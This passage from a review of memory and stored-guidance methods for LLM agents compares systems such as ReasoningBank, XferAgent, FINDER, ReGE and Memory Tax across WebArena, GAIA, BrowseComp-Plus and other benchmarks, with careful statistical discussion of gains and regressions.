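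On WebArena, without its map tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7 to 46.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents also needed fewer steps. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they averaged 8.3 instead of 9.7. Recalling raw runs raised the success rate by at most 1.6 points. Agent Workflow Memory raised it by 3.6 points with one model and lowered it by 0.9 with another.

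This test has nearly 700 tasks, so an unpaired difference has a standard error of less than 3 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the two larger gains. But the agent kept adding lessons as it worked through the tasks in sequence, so their order may have affected the results. Most of the tasks also involve only one website, which the agent visits repeatedly. The few tasks that involve several sites provide little evidence either way, since the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash solved four of them instead of three.

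GAIA is a harder test of transfer because its questions have less in common. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, collected lessons from 165 of its validation questions, froze them, and tested several memory methods on the 301 test questions. Their own method, XferAgent, lets several agents share lessons. Each agent keeps its own store, and a common store holds versions without the details of the original task. The system chooses lessons for a new question based on how similar they are to it, how they are connected to other relevant lessons, and how often agents succeeded after reading them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

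| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 48.17 | 27.57 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.18 | 26.91 |
| Mem0 | 44.85 | 25.91 |
| XferAgent | 52.16 | 29.57 |

XferAgent answered 12 more questions than the agent without memory with GPT-5.6 Luna and six more with Qwen3-Next. ReasoningBank answered slightly fewer than the agent without memory with both models. Three other memory methods also scored below that agent with GPT-5.6 Luna.

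None of the differences in the table is large enough to be sure of. With 301 questions, an unpaired difference has a standard error of about 4 points, the same size as XferAgent's gain, and Li, Bai and colleagues do not report the gains and regressions needed for a paired comparison. The five low scores with GPT-5.6 Luna are also weaker evidence of harm than five independent comparisons would be, because all five are compared with the same result without memory. If that result was high by chance, all five methods would look harmful.

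A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how much luck can matter. The researchers varied some of XferAgent's settings and tested it on the same 45 questions each time. According to their logs, two of the settings had no effect on which lessons the agent received. Accuracy still ranged from 46.67 percent (21 correct answers) to 57.78 percent (26 correct answers) across the values of those two settings.

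ReasoningBank may have done better on WebArena because lessons about a website help when the agent returns to it, whereas a GAIA question seldom resembles an earlier one. The effect of a method does vary with the kind of task. *Memory Tax* (2026), which compares ReasoningBank and three other methods on a small model, reports that distilled workflows or strategies could outperform recalled raw runs on web tasks, but that several of the same methods did worse than raw runs on tool-use tasks.

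### Learning to search on BrowseComp-Plus

Li, Qi and colleagues ran the largest test of transfer in search, using 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions for learning and 630 others for testing, with four models whose weights stayed fixed. In their method, FINDER, the agent attempts each learning question several times. When some attempts succeed and others fail, a model compares each failure with the successful run that used the fewest searches and looks for the point where they diverged. It then writes a lesson for one of three stages: finding a candidate, verifying it, or deciding whether to answer. For the first two stages, it also tests a better query on the search engine the agent will use. An editor adds, merges or deletes lessons within a size limit. The agent reads the resulting playbook with every test question.

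The researchers compared FINDER with ACE and with HiExp, a method from *Beyond Stochastic Exploration* (Hao, Feng and colleagues, 2026). HiExp also compares successful and failed runs, but it groups the lessons by similarity and merges each group into a broader strategy. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 630 test questions.

| Agent's model | No memory | ACE | HiExp | FINDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
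| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.0 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.3 | 36.0 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.3 | 28.0 | 31.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5 | 39.4 | 39.7 | 44.1 |

FINDER adds 3.7 to 19.2 points, while the other two methods add little and slightly lower the smallest model's score. Li, Qi and colleagues also counted gains and regressions, which allows a paired comparison. These are the counts for Qwen3.6, with standard errors from the formula above.

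| Method | Gains | Regressions | Net effect in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINDER | 140 | 19 | +19.2 | 1.8 |
| HiExp | 70 | 38 | +5.1 | 1.6 |
| ACE | 67 | 57 | +1.6 | 1.8 |

FINDER's effect is about ten times its standard error, HiExp's is about three times, and ACE's can't be distinguished from zero. With ACE, the agent still got wrong 57 of the roughly 166 questions it had answered correctly without memory. Some of these losses would have happened anyway. Lee and colleagues' agent failed 9.7 percent of its solved tasks on an unguided rerun, and at that rate Qwen3.6 would have lost about 16 questions. That is close to FINDER's 19 and far below ACE's 57, although the two agents and their tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

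The standard errors don't account for variation between learning runs. Each method learned only once per model, and repeating the learning might have produced a better or worse playbook.

#### Where the gains came from

A better search doesn't always lead to more correct answers, because an agent that avoids one kind of failure can still fail in another way. A language model sorted the failed runs by their main cause. Without memory, Qwen3.6 failed mostly because it didn't find the right material or managed the process badly, for example by searching until it ran out of turns. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ACE reduced process failures from 96 to 46, but cases in which the agent did not base its answer properly on the evidence rose from 7 to 37, and failures to find the material rose slightly.

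Lessons on the right subject were not enough either. About half of ACE's lessons for Qwen3.6 concerned finding material, yet failures to find it rose from 311 to 318. Li, Qi and colleagues suggest that many lessons name a problem without giving the agent an action it can take. ACE's lesson from the question about Vanuatu was to list all past leaders of the candidate countries and compare their names with the clue. The agent only has a search box, so it can't do this directly. FINDER's lesson was to search for the most distinctive clue by itself and add the others later. Its example of a good query is "Vanuatu official language Bislama", but an agent can write that query only after it has found the country, so the example helps less than it seems to.

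FINDER's playbooks also contain advice about when to stop. Once a candidate fits the rarest clues, the agent should run at most one more query to confirm it and then answer. This suits agents that waste turns on needless checks, but it could be risky when a source is misleading. On the 140 questions that Qwen3.6 solved only with the playbook, it made about as many searches as it had without it, but 7.5 fewer repeated queries per question. It used up its search or turn limit on 17.1 percent of these questions without the playbook and on none with it.

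Three details make the gains weaker evidence of learning from experience. FINDER needs the correct answers to the questions it learns from. Some of what it learns is how to satisfy the judge, since four of the five lessons about deciding that DeepSeek-V4-Flash received concern the form of the answer, such as leaving out a company's suffix. Qwen3.6 also had unusual room for improvement, because the smaller and older Qwen3.5-9B scored 14 points higher without memory.

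The most important caveat is that most of Qwen3.6's 19-point gain may come from a part of the playbook that FINDER does not learn. Every playbook begins with a fixed text that describes the three stages and gives general advice on using the search engine. When the researchers removed all of Qwen3.6's lessons about finding and verifying, only this text and one learned lesson remained. Accuracy was still 42.9 percent, compared with 45.6 percent with the full playbook and 26.3 percent without one. Two other versions, each with the lessons for only one stage, scored just over 40 percent. Li, Qi and colleagues did not test the fixed text alone, and they acknowledge that their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the lessons.

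### Separating guidance from training

Some search agents combine stored guidance with training. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026), which describes one such system, explains that memory adds little when a model has not been trained to plan searches, because the model makes poor use of the runs it recalls. The training method is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and its weights are updated to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Tests that remove one part of such a system at a time can show how much the guidance contributed.

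Hao and colleagues most clearly separate the effect of lessons from the effect of training. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and they counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected one. With the original weights, lessons raised average accuracy from 35.9 to 41.0 percent, a gain of 5.1 points. Reinforcement learning without lessons raised it from 35.9 to 49.6 percent, a gain of 13.7 points. Lessons and training together raised it to 57.9 percent.

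The 8.3-point gain includes the effect of having lessons in the prompt during training, which changed what the model learned, so it does not measure how much lessons help an agent that is already trained. All the effects were smaller on question sets not used for training. Lessons alone raised accuracy from 24.2 to 27.3 percent, training alone raised it to 30.3, and the two together raised it to 34.0.

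*APEx*, the system that keeps workflow summaries and skill documents, also continues to train during the test. It has a planner, an executor that searches, and a distiller that writes the skill documents. After each test question, language models assess the answer without seeing the correct one, and the system updates the planner's weights. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions, two with images and two with text only.

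| Version of APEx | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.5 | |
| No workflow summaries or skill documents | 59.4 | 10.1 |
| Untrained executor | 61.1 | 8.4 |
| Untrained planner | 67.7 | 1.8 |
| Untrained distiller | 67.2 | 2.3 |
| No training during the test | 65.3 | 4.2 |

On the same four sets, a plain ReAct agent with the executor's original model averaged 31.1 percent. The full system scored 38.4 points higher, and 28.3 of those points remained when it had no stored guidance. Those 28.3 points came from training and from adding a separate planner model. The other 10.1 points probably overstate the benefit of the guidance. The planner had learned to work with guidance in its prompt, so it may have done worse without it than a planner that had never had any.

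*LightSearcher* (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used lessons only during training. Every few steps of reinforcement learning, a model compared good and bad runs and wrote advice. The researchers added this advice and an example of a successful run to the prompt for the next attempts. The reward also favoured correct answers that took fewer searches. Late in training, the advice made little difference to the agent's performance, so the researchers left it out of the finished agent's prompt.

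On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, LightSearcher scored 54.1 on F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Without the written advice during training, it scored 50.2. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which had no advice, examples or reward for fewer searches, it scored 51.3, so the fairest estimate of the whole method's gain over ordinary training is 2.8 points. The main benefit was efficiency. Searches per question fell from 2.16 to 1.62, and across four question sets LightSearcher made 39.6 percent fewer searches than ReSearch, a leading trained search agent, with similar accuracy.

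### Retrying the same task

Other studies report large gains when the guidance comes from earlier attempts at the same task the agent is tested on. In *ReGE* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted each task four times. The same model then read shortened records of all four attempts, without being told which had succeeded, and wrote a plan. A fresh agent used this plan to attempt the task from the beginning. The average success rate across four benchmarks rose by 9.9 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and by 8.8 points with Claude Sonnet 5.

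The plan can include facts that are useful only for that task. One BrowseComp-Plus question asked who had succeeded a scientist as director of a research centre. An earlier attempt had found the answer, Leon Dexter Batchelor. The plan named the centre and the scientist and listed two documents by number. The fresh agent opened both documents and gave the correct answer.

Because the four original attempts are already available, a fair test compares stored guidance with other ways of using them. On BrowseComp-Plus, the simplest is to take the most common of the four answers.

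| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 64.1 | 74.3 |
| Most common of four answers | 74.0 | 84.6 |
| ReGE | 76.6 | 87.5 |

Most of the gain over a single attempt therefore doesn't require written guidance. ReGE adds another 2.6 or 2.9 points and uses about 4.5 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

The gain also depended on whether one of the first attempts had succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the four attempts had mixed results on 20.6 percent of the BrowseComp-Plus questions. On these, the success rate rose from 43.9 to 91.8 percent, which accounts for about 10 of the 12.5 points gained overall. Where all four attempts had failed, it rose only from 5.1 to 7.6 percent. In a separate test on 300 questions with Claude Sonnet 5, plans helped because of the information they contained about the particular question. A plan written without any earlier attempts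 raised the success rate only from 74.7 to 75.7 percent, while a plan based on one attempt raised it to 84.3 percent and a plan based on four raised it to 88.3.

Li, Bai and colleagues also had XferAgent attempt the same 165 GAIA questions three times, and it updated its lessons after each pass. The share of questions it had answered correctly at least once rose from 56.4 percent after the first pass to 74.6 percent after the third. An agent without any lessons would also improve by this measure, because every pass gives it another chance. In Allard and colleagues' tests on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the agent without memory succeeded in 36.7 percent of its attempts but solved 64.2 percent of the tasks at least once in three tries. Li, Bai and colleagues point out that their agent without memory had only one pass, so the comparison does not control for the extra attempts.

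Retrying can still be worth the cost when a single task matters enough. On a subset of 468 tasks from the four benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Luna with ReGE averaged 67.4 percent, about the same as a single attempt by the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol (67.0 percent). Including the four initial attempts, Luna with ReGE cost 28 percent as much per task as Sol.

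## Experiments that vary what is stored and how it is used

Comparing an agent's performance with and without stored guidance measures the effect of the whole memory system. To find out which part matters, researchers keep the tasks and the model the same and change one thing, such as the form of the lessons or how many of them the agent reads. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the parts of an agent interact, so each result holds only for the configuration tested.

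### Abstract lessons and raw runs

ExpG's agent and the agent Allard and colleagues tested both did better with short written lessons than with raw runs. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared four forms of guidance on coding tasks. It made the test harder by taking the guidance for each benchmark only from other benchmarks.

GPT-5-mini first attempted tasks from six benchmarks, ranging from short programming problems to bugs in large software projects and machine-learning research. The same model judged the runs and wrote them up. A raw run kept the commands and their output but not the agent's reasoning. A workflow kept only the commands that served a particular goal. A summary was a paragraph explaining what the agent had done and why it had succeeded or failed. An insight stated a general lesson without naming any files. Before each new task, the agent read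 the three stored items that best matched it. The table shows how many tasks the agent solved at least once in three attempts, calculated from the percentages for each benchmark.

| Form of guidance | Tasks solved (of 491) | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 257 | 52.3 |
| Raw runs | 262 | 53.4 |
| Workflows | 264 | 53.8 |
| Summaries | 268 | 54.6 |
| Insights | 275 | 56.0 |

More abstract forms did better, but the differences are small. With 491 tasks, an unpaired difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 3.7-point rise with insights would not be convincing on its own. Insights also raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder's by 1.8, which makes a real effect more likely. But Kim and colleagues tried the other three forms only with GPT-5-mini, so the ranking of the forms is based on one model.

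The ranking also varied by benchmark. Raw runs did slightly better than insights on both sets of short programming problems. On Terminal-Bench, where the agent works through a command line, raw runs lowered the number of solved tasks from 28 to 24, while insights raised it to 32. In one case of imitation going wrong, a stored run included a call that the installed library had rejected, along with the error message. The agent imitated this run on a new task, and its own attempt ended in an error.

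To test abstraction separately from format, the researchers had a model guess which task each insight came from. They compared the 30 percent of insights that revealed the most about their task with the 30 percent that revealed the least. The more general insights did better by 1.1 points on average, a difference in the same direction as the earlier result but too small to be conclusive.

GPT-5 also sorted the tasks that the agent solved only with insights by how the insights had helped. Knowledge of particular algorithms accounted for 5.5 percent of these cases. Most of the useful advice concerned procedure, such as following the required output format or testing a change before submitting it. In one case, a lesson about writing quick tests, drawn from a programming puzzle, helped the agent fix a bug in Django, a web framework.

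### How a sound lesson can do harm

Kim and colleagues also looked at tasks that the agent solved only without guidance, and found three main causes of negative transfer. Sometimes a stored item looked similar to the task but came from a different kind of problem, and the agent adopted its assumptions. Sometimes a lesson about checking one's work, the same kind of advice that helped with the Django bug, gave the agent false confidence. The agent wrote a superficial test, passed it, and stopped before checking the task's requirements. In other cases, the agent stuck with a practice that had worked before, although the new task called for something else. One agent applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ task.

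These failures can happen even when the stored lesson is true, because the agent may recall it where it does not fit or apply it badly. Kim and colleagues tested two ways of improving selection on three of the benchmarks, and both scored lower than selecting three items by vector similarity alone. Vector similarity scored 63.0 percent, compared with 58.4 percent without guidance. The score was 59.8 percent when a model chose the best three of 20 candidates, and 60.8 percent when a model rewrote the recalled items to suit the task. They suggest that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need later.

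### Lessons from failed runs

*MuSEAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether failed runs are worth keeping. The agent, which used Qwen3-VL-32B as its model, answered multiple-choice questions about images with tools that crop a picture, locate an object or read text. The system split each past run into steps. GPT-4o rated each step from 0 to 10 in hindsight and wrote short advice about it, and the system stored the steps that scored at least 5. The researchers built one store from runs with correct answers, one from runs with incorrect answers, and one from both. The table gives accuracy in percent.

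| Source of the stored steps | V* Bench (96 questions) | HR-Bench (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No stored guidance | 70.8 | 66.0 |
| Correct runs | 71.9 | 72.0 |
| Incorrect runs | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Both | 85.4 | 78.0 |

A store built from incorrect runs did better on average than one built from correct runs, at 76 percent against 72. That is a difference of eight questions out of 196, which could easily be due to chance. On V* Bench questions about an object's attributes, such as its colour, the agent answered 44 of 58 correctly with incorrect runs and 36 with correct ones. The order reversed on questions about where one object was relative to another, where the agent answered 29 of 38 correctly with incorrect runs, 33 with correct runs and 32 with no guidance. Using both kinds of run worked best, but that store was also larger, and in Kim and colleagues' tests a larger store helped even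 when the kind of guidance stayed the same.

Even when the store is built from incorrect runs, the system keeps only the steps with acceptable ratings. A run can take several sensible steps and still end in a wrong answer, so such a store is not a collection of mistakes. In one published example, the agent had to name the colour of an umbrella. Locating the umbrella was rated 9, while trying to read text on it was rated 1, with a note that reading text does not help with colour. The system would discard that note under the threshold of 5, even though it is the kind of warning a failure can provide. Stricter thresholds lowered accuracy, and Wang, Jin and colleagues did not report results for a looser one.

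The result is only suggestive for search agents. An agent that answers questions about pictures repeats a few kinds of mistake, such as judging a colour before finding the object, and a reviewer can often see which step went wrong. A failed search is harder to diagnose because the query may have been poor, the source may have been wrong, or the agent may have misread a good page. In Allard and colleagues' small search test, lessons from failures also did better.

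A failed run seems to be most useful when there is a successful one to compare it with. In tool-calling experiments, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, built their store from eight attempts at each training task, so a model could compare failures with successes. Later, when the agent attempted each new task only once, adding lessons from every run often worked less well than adding them from successful runs alone. The researchers' explanation is that a single failure gives the model too little information to find the cause, so it may write a misleading lesson. Their system therefore has the agent retry the task with the proposed lesson, up to three times, and stores the lesson only if a retry succeeds. FINDER also compares failed runs with successful ones.

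### The model that writes the lessons

In Wang, Jin and colleagues' tests, which model rated the steps and wrote the advice mattered about as much as which runs were chosen. Accuracy on V* Bench was 78.1 percent when Qwen3-VL-32B rated the steps and wrote the advice for itself, compared with 85.4 percent when GPT-4o did so. A bigger model was not always better, since accuracy was only 77.1 percent with the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B.

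Kim and colleagues found that agents could use insights written by other models, but usually did better with their own. On three benchmarks, GPT-5-mini averaged 51.5 percent per attempt without guidance, 54.3 percent with its own insights, 52.8 percent with insights from Qwen3-Coder, and 51.8 percent with those from DeepSeek V3.2. These results are compatible with the GPT-4o study, because that study used GPT-4o to supply judgment that a weaker model lacked, while Kim and colleagues exchanged insights among three fairly capable coding models.

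### How much to recall

Wang, Jin and colleagues' agent did best when each query to its store returned three items. Accuracy rose as the number of items went from one to three and fell slightly at four and five, though it stayed above the score without guidance. The agent could query the store up to three times before an action, so the prompt could include as many as nine items. Three was also the best number of queries.

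In *MemCollab* (2026), which distils lessons by contrasting runs from different models, performance also rose with the first few recalled items and then fell. The number at which it began to fall depended on the task, but three items worked consistently well. In *BrainMem* (2026), a study of simulated household robots, two recalled experiences gave the best balance between variety and brevity.

These studies all found that recalling more can eventually hurt, but they don't establish three as the right number of items. On a test of about 100 questions, a slight drop from three items to four amounts to only a few answers, which could easily be chance. An item can also be anything from a sentence to a complete run. Allard and colleagues gave their agent 20 short lessons at once, FINDER's agent read an entire playbook, and both agents improved.

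A system that recalls from raw runs may have to choose which steps to recall as well as how many. Chen and Sun (2026), in *When Does Overlap Help?*, studied this problem with a system called OSU-Mem. It sorts the steps of a long record into groups, such as the steps that use one tool or the steps that mention one account number. A step can belong to several groups. To find relevant steps, the system picks the groups that best match the query and then opens them.

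Overlapping groups give each step more than one chance of being found. If a step belongs to two groups and the system opens each with a probability of 30 percent, independently, the chance of reaching the step is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. In practice the benefit is smaller, because the system can open only a limited number of groups. However, the system scores each group by the average of its steps' vectors. If only one of a group's 20 steps is relevant, the other 19 dominate the average and the system may skip the group. Ranking every step individually avoids this problem.

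Chen and Sun tested both approaches on records they made by joining short customer-service runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Over all 328 queries, overlapping groups had no advantage over ranking individual steps. The groups did better on the 17 percent of queries where the needed steps shared both a tool and an entity, such as an account number. They did worse where the needed steps shared neither, by 12.9 points when the system could return 256 tokens and by 36.4 points when it could return 512. The test was somewhat artificial because Chen and Sun built each query's vector from the steps it was supposed to find, with some noise added. They also measured only whether the system found the right steps, not whether an agent completed more tasks.

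### Memory between attempts at the same task

The effect of memory may also depend on how the agent generates its attempts. Li and Tao (2026), in *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, examined this by comparing three ways of generating attempts. Two of them have "search" in their names, but they explore possible actions rather than documents. The memory passed between attempts at a single task and was then discarded.

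- In best-of-N, the agent makes N complete attempts and the system selects one of them.
- In beam search, the agent proposes several actions at each step, a model scores them, and the agent continues from the best few.
- In tree search (here Monte Carlo tree search), the agent explores a branching tree of actions, returns repeatedly to promising branches, and updates their scores according to where they lead.

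Li and Tao compared three kinds of memory with a no-memory baseline. The simplest shows the agent the actions it has just proposed for the same step, with their results, before it proposes another. In the second, a model lists facts that an attempt revealed about the environment, such as the name of a database table. In the third, called reflection, a model writes advice after a poor attempt, much as in Reflexion.

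WikiSQL (51 questions) and WikiTQ (49) require database queries, and KGQA (69) requires following links in Freebase, a large collection of facts. Li and Tao picked 60 of the KGQA questions because a plain agent had got them wrong, so the KGQA scores describe hard questions. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. Beam search and tree search can't be used there because commands change the environment and the agent can't return to an earlier state. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on KGQA and the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 elsewhere. Sonnet also scored the steps and wrote the reflections and facts, without access to the correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

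| Attempts | Memory | WikiSQL | WikiTQ | KGQA | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | None | 39.2 | 28.6 | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| Best-of-5 | None | 49.0 | 40.8 | 31.9 | 23.6 |
| Best-of-5 | Reflection | 58.8 | 49.0 | 33.3 | 25.8 |
| Best-of-5 | Facts | 47.1 | 34.7 | 31.9 | 25.8 |
| Beam search | None | 27.5 | 26.5 | 7.2 | – |
| Beam search | Other proposed actions | 39.2 | 30.6 | 27.5 | – |
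| Tree search | None | 49.0 | 38.8 | 23.2 | – |
| Tree search | Other proposed actions | 47.1 | 36.7 | 34.8 | – |
| Tree search | Reflection | 60.8 | 44.9 | 34.8 | – |
| Tree search | Facts | 47.1 | 38.8 | – | – |

The best-of-5 scores count a question as solved if any of the five attempts was right. A user who needs one answer would get a correct one less often than these scores suggest, because the system would have to pick the right attempt.

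#### Reflection and tree search

Reflection raised the score in all seven comparisons, but the rise was statistically significant only under tree search, on WikiSQL and KGQA. WikiSQL had six gains and no regressions, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 3.1 percent of the time. KGQA had ten gains and two regressions, for which the figure is 3.9 percent. Under best-of-5, no result was close to the usual 5 percent threshold.

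Li and Tao suggest that tree search filters out bad advice. When a reflection recommends a wrong step, the scoring model can reject that step and try another branch, whereas an agent making a complete attempt follows the advice to the end. One WikiSQL question was about a game by the developer 3G Studios. The answer was in a table called "SWAT Games", but the agent kept looking in more obviously named tables. A reflection then recommended looking for a table with a developer column. With tree search, the agent found the right table, while all five attempts under best-of-5 ended in an apology. The regression counts partly support this explanation, since tree search had fewer regressions than best-of-5 on WikiSQL and KGQA but one more on WikiTQ.

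However, the results do not show that reflection works better with tree search. Li and Tao compared tree search and best-of-5 directly, both with reflection, and found no significant difference on any benchmark. On KGQA the two methods finished one question apart, and reflection appeared to help tree search more because tree search had started from a lower score. On WikiSQL, the best-of-5 score with reflection is uncertain, because 58.8 percent of the 51 questions is 30 correct answers but the direct comparison counts 27. With reflection, tree search cost about $31 on those questions and best-of-5 cost $5.

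#### Showing the agent its other proposals

The strongest result in the study involves no written lessons. On KGQA, beam search improved from 7.2 to 27.5 percent when the agent could see the other actions it had proposed, with 17 gains and three regressions. Beam search had been doing badly because the proposals were often identical. After a database error, for instance, they might all be apologies, so the scoring model had nothing better to choose. Seeing the earlier proposals led the agent to try something else. On WikiSQL, though, this change only raised beam search to 39.2 percent, the same as a single plain attempt.

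Under tree search on KGQA, showing the other proposals worked exactly as well as reflection, and nine of the ten additional questions answered correctly were the same for both methods. Testing only reflection might have led researchers to credit the written advice for an improvement that simpler information could also produce. But on WikiSQL, reflection did much better than showing the proposals.

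Li and Tao made 23 comparisons, so one or two could fall below the 5 percent threshold by chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the beam-search result on KGQA comes close to significance. They also tested only one agent model on each benchmark, so their results don't show whether the same pattern would appear with other models.

### Shorter runs and higher costs

Stored facts did not change accuracy significantly in any of Li and Tao's tests, but they made runs shorter. Under best-of-5, the average attempt fell from 6.1 to 4.9 steps on WikiSQL, from 5.8 to 4.7 on WikiTQ and from 8.9 to 6.6 on KGQA, reductions of 19 to 26 percent. The agent saved steps because it no longer had to rediscover the environment. It skipped listing the database's tables in 70 to 77 percent of later attempts with stored facts, compared with 4 to 5 percent without memory. The tests were too small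 to rule out some loss of accuracy, and on WikiTQ there were three regressions and no gains.

The shorter runs still cost more in total. On WikiSQL, the agent's own costs fell from $2.20 to $1.68, but extracting the facts with a more expensive model brought the total to $2.66. Total costs also rose on the other three benchmarks. Extracting the facts with a cheaper model might reverse this if the facts were as good.

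Stored facts can also stop an agent from exploring. One KGQA question asked which Facebook founder was influenced by Jeff Bezos. The agent had stored the correct fact that entries for Facebook's founders have no "influenced by" field. It then avoided the subject of influence altogether, although it could have found Mark Zuckerberg by starting from the entry for Bezos.

Adding facts to reflection unexpectedly lowered accuracy (from 58.8 to 52.9 percent on WikiSQL), and the agent skipped listing the tables in only 20 percent of later attempts. In one example, the facts already named the right table, but the agent followed a plan in the reflection that began with listing all the tables.

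#### Elaborate methods against simple recall

*Memory Tax* also compares ReasoningBank and three other methods with a second baseline, which recalls the raw runs from the two most similar past tasks. Of the other three methods, Memᵖ writes step-by-step workflows, G-Memory links general insights to past tasks and condensed runs, and SkillPro chooses a skill for the agent at every step. All four methods learned from each benchmark's training or development tasks and were then tested on new tasks with their stores frozen. The model was Qwen3.5-4B. Scores are percentages or points out of 100 on each benchmark's own measure.

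| Method | ALFWorld (household) | WebShop (web) | Mind2Web (web) | BigCodeBench (coding) | AppWorld (tools) | τ²-bench (tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.2 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 16.9 | 12.5 | 61.0 |
| Two raw runs | 73.1 | 38.4 | 45.3 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 69.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 62.7 | 34.3 | 49.9 | 14.9 | 14.3 | 51.0 |
| Memᵖ | 76.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 20.3 | 14.3 | 62.0 |
| G-Memory | 73.9 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 | 22.6 | 78.0 |
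| SkillPro | 47.0 | 42.5 | 43.6 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 55.0 |

On coding and tool use, the more elaborate memory methods rarely beat raw runs. None did on BigCodeBench or AppWorld, and only G-Memory did on τ²-bench, by nine tasks out of 100. SkillPro scored below the agent without memory on all six benchmarks and used at least twice as many tokens on each. Most methods beat raw runs on the web tasks, but raw runs lowered scores there, so beating them doesn't show that a method helped. No form of memory improved scores on WebShop, and only ReasoningBank did on Mind2Web, by 1.4 points.

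Memory often shortened the runs here too, but it did not reduce the tokens they used. On ALFWorld, using raw runs as memory cut the average from 32.1 steps to 22.7 but raised tokens per task from about 76,000 to 235,000, because the agent had much more to read. On AppWorld, steps fell by 11 percent and tokens rose by 22 percent. Li and Tao's results with stored facts show the same pattern. In both studies, counting only the agent's steps would hide the increase in total computation.

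All the results in the table come from one small model, which may be worse than larger ones at applying abstract advice. This may partly explain why raw runs did so well here and so poorly in Kim and colleagues' tests. Another likely reason is that the past tasks resembled the new ones more closely in *Memory Tax*. Its runs came from the same benchmark as the test, so copying their steps could work, while Kim and colleagues took theirs from other benchmarks.

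Wang, Jin and colleagues' results show that the guidance's similarity to the new task matters even when its form stays the same. Advice from the same set of visual questions as the task raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 55.7 to 65.3 percent, while advice from the other three sets raised it only to 59.6. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because ExpG's agent also had full runs from its own benchmark and barely improved. None of these studies varied both form and similarity, which would be needed to separate their effects.

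## Tests on long sequences of tasks

A test built as a sequence lets researchers decide in advance how much each task shares with earlier ones. It is also closer to daily use than most of the tests described so far, in which researchers collected runs on one set of tasks, turned them into guidance, and scored the agent on another set. An agent in daily use has no separate learning phase. It has to write notes after each task without knowing what will come next, and the store keeps growing. One score at the end can't show whether new notes have made useful old ones harder to find.

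*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that memory systems now score close to the maximum on questions about past conversations. Those questions don't require the agent to act, so they don't show whether memory improves its actions. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) applied methods that automatically improve an agent twice, the second time as new tasks arrived. The gains from the two rounds added up only when the method also guarded against regressions.

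### Comparing an agent with its wiped copy

An agent's score may rise along a sequence only because the later tasks are easier, and it may fall while the agent is learning if they are harder. In *ContinualSkillBench*, for example, each of five domains has 100 linked subtasks that get steadily harder. Researchers therefore run a no-memory baseline on the same sequence, using a second copy of the agent whose memory is wiped before each task. The difference between the two copies' scores at each point shows how much the agent has learned from earlier tasks.

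The comparison supports three measures:

- Improvement on new tasks is how much better the agent does than its wiped copy on tasks that neither has seen.
- Retention is how much of its advantage the agent still has on an old task after working on others.
- Cost per returning task is what the agent spends, in attempts, steps or tokens, on a kind of task it has met before.

An agent that memorises a solution to every task can have excellent retention and no improvement on new tasks.

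Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, combine cost and learning in one formula. Let *U*₀ be what the wiped copy spends over the whole sequence and *U* what the agent spends. *U*\* is what an agent with perfect memory would spend, which is the same as the wiped copy on the first encounter with each task and nothing on its returns. The share learned is then

*L* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / (*U*₀ − *U*\*).

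Suppose a task comes up eight times and the wiped copy spends 4 units each time, or 32 in total. An agent with perfect memory would spend 4 in total, so the learnable budget is 28. If the agent being tested spends 4 units the first time and 2 on each of the seven repeats, its total is 18. It has saved 14 of the 28 units, so *L* is 0.5. If bad notes make the agent spend more than its wiped copy, *L* is negative. For tests after the sequence, Lenton and colleagues use a simpler figure, the share of the wiped copy's total spending that the agent saves.

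### Research questions that build on each other

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), from Ohio State University, uses task sequences with a known amount of reuse. Its compositional sequences are designed so that solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks are useful in later ones, while its naive sequences offer no such guarantee. The tasks cover coding, deep research (questions that take many searches) and language reasoning. The researchers compared several kinds of memory, including their own MemProbe, which stores interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable ones.

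Naive sequences showed little difference between the memory designs, while compositional sequences showed more clearly which designs helped an agent learn. On naive sequences and held-out tasks, memory often brought only small gains and sometimes made the agent perform worse. A benchmark of loosely related tasks could therefore make a good memory design look no better than a poor one.

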